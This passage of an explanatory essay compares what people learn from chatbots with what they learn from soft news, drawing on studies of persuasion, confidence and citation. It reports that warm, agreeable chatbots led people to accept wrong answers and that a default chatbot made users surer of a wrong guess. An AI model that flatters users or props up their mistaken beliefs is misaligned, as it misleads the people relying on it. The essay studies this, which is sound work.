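People seem to learn more from chatbots than from soft news. In surveys, soft news viewers paid more attention to some issues but showed little sign of knowing more, whereas people assigned to use chatbots did better on tests. The chatbot experiments also provide stronger evidence of cause, because the researchers decided what each participant used.

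However, the two kinds of research measure different things. Prior tested what people knew after months or years of watching what they liked. Luettgau and colleagues gave people a topic and tested them right after they researched it. Their results show what people can learn from a chatbot when they try, but may not apply to someone who asks an occasional question while doing something else.

People's impressions are also favourable, though they are weak evidence of learning. Users of the voting-advice chatbot typically gave a 5 out of 7 when asked whether they understood the political landscape better. Luettgau and colleagues found that 87% of British people who had used chatbots for political information before the 2024 election considered them accurate.

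Chatbots can make people more or less confident. BallotBot made voters less overconfident, while the default chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle made people surer of a wrong guess. The voters were looking up answers in official material, but the puzzle-solvers already had a theory that the chatbot could support. People are probably most at risk of feeling better informed than they are when they ask a chatbot about something they already believe.

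### Whether people discount a friendly answer

Unlike a joke, a compliment gives people no reason to doubt the figure that follows it, so the comparison with satire does not apply to how much people discount what they are told. In the experiments on flattery and warmth, people considered agreeable chatbots just as objective as critical ones and were, if anything, more likely to accept a wrong answer from a warm chatbot.

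Participants in Costello and colleagues' study changed their minds almost as much when they knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Those who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, but the effect was still about 11 points among people with fairly low trust. Sceptical users therefore still accept corrections when the chatbot is right, but their scepticism gives them little protection when it is wrong.

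### What changes when everyone gets a separate answer

A chatbot user can ask for evidence and keep asking until the answer makes sense, which wasn't possible for a viewer who heard on Entertainment Tonight that the 1998 missile strikes resembled *Wag the Dog*. But being able to reply may matter less than it seems. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, a single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Much of the benefit may come from an answer that addresses the person's own reasons, which a television programme can't do for each of its millions of viewers.

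Auditors can't read all of chatbots' answers the way Baum read soft news transcripts, so they have to guess what users ask. The answers also vary by product. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers to Suzgun and colleagues' questions, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, possibly because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site.

Soft news could mislead people through the stories its producers chose. Users choose much of what a chatbot covers, so their own mistakes can shape its answers.
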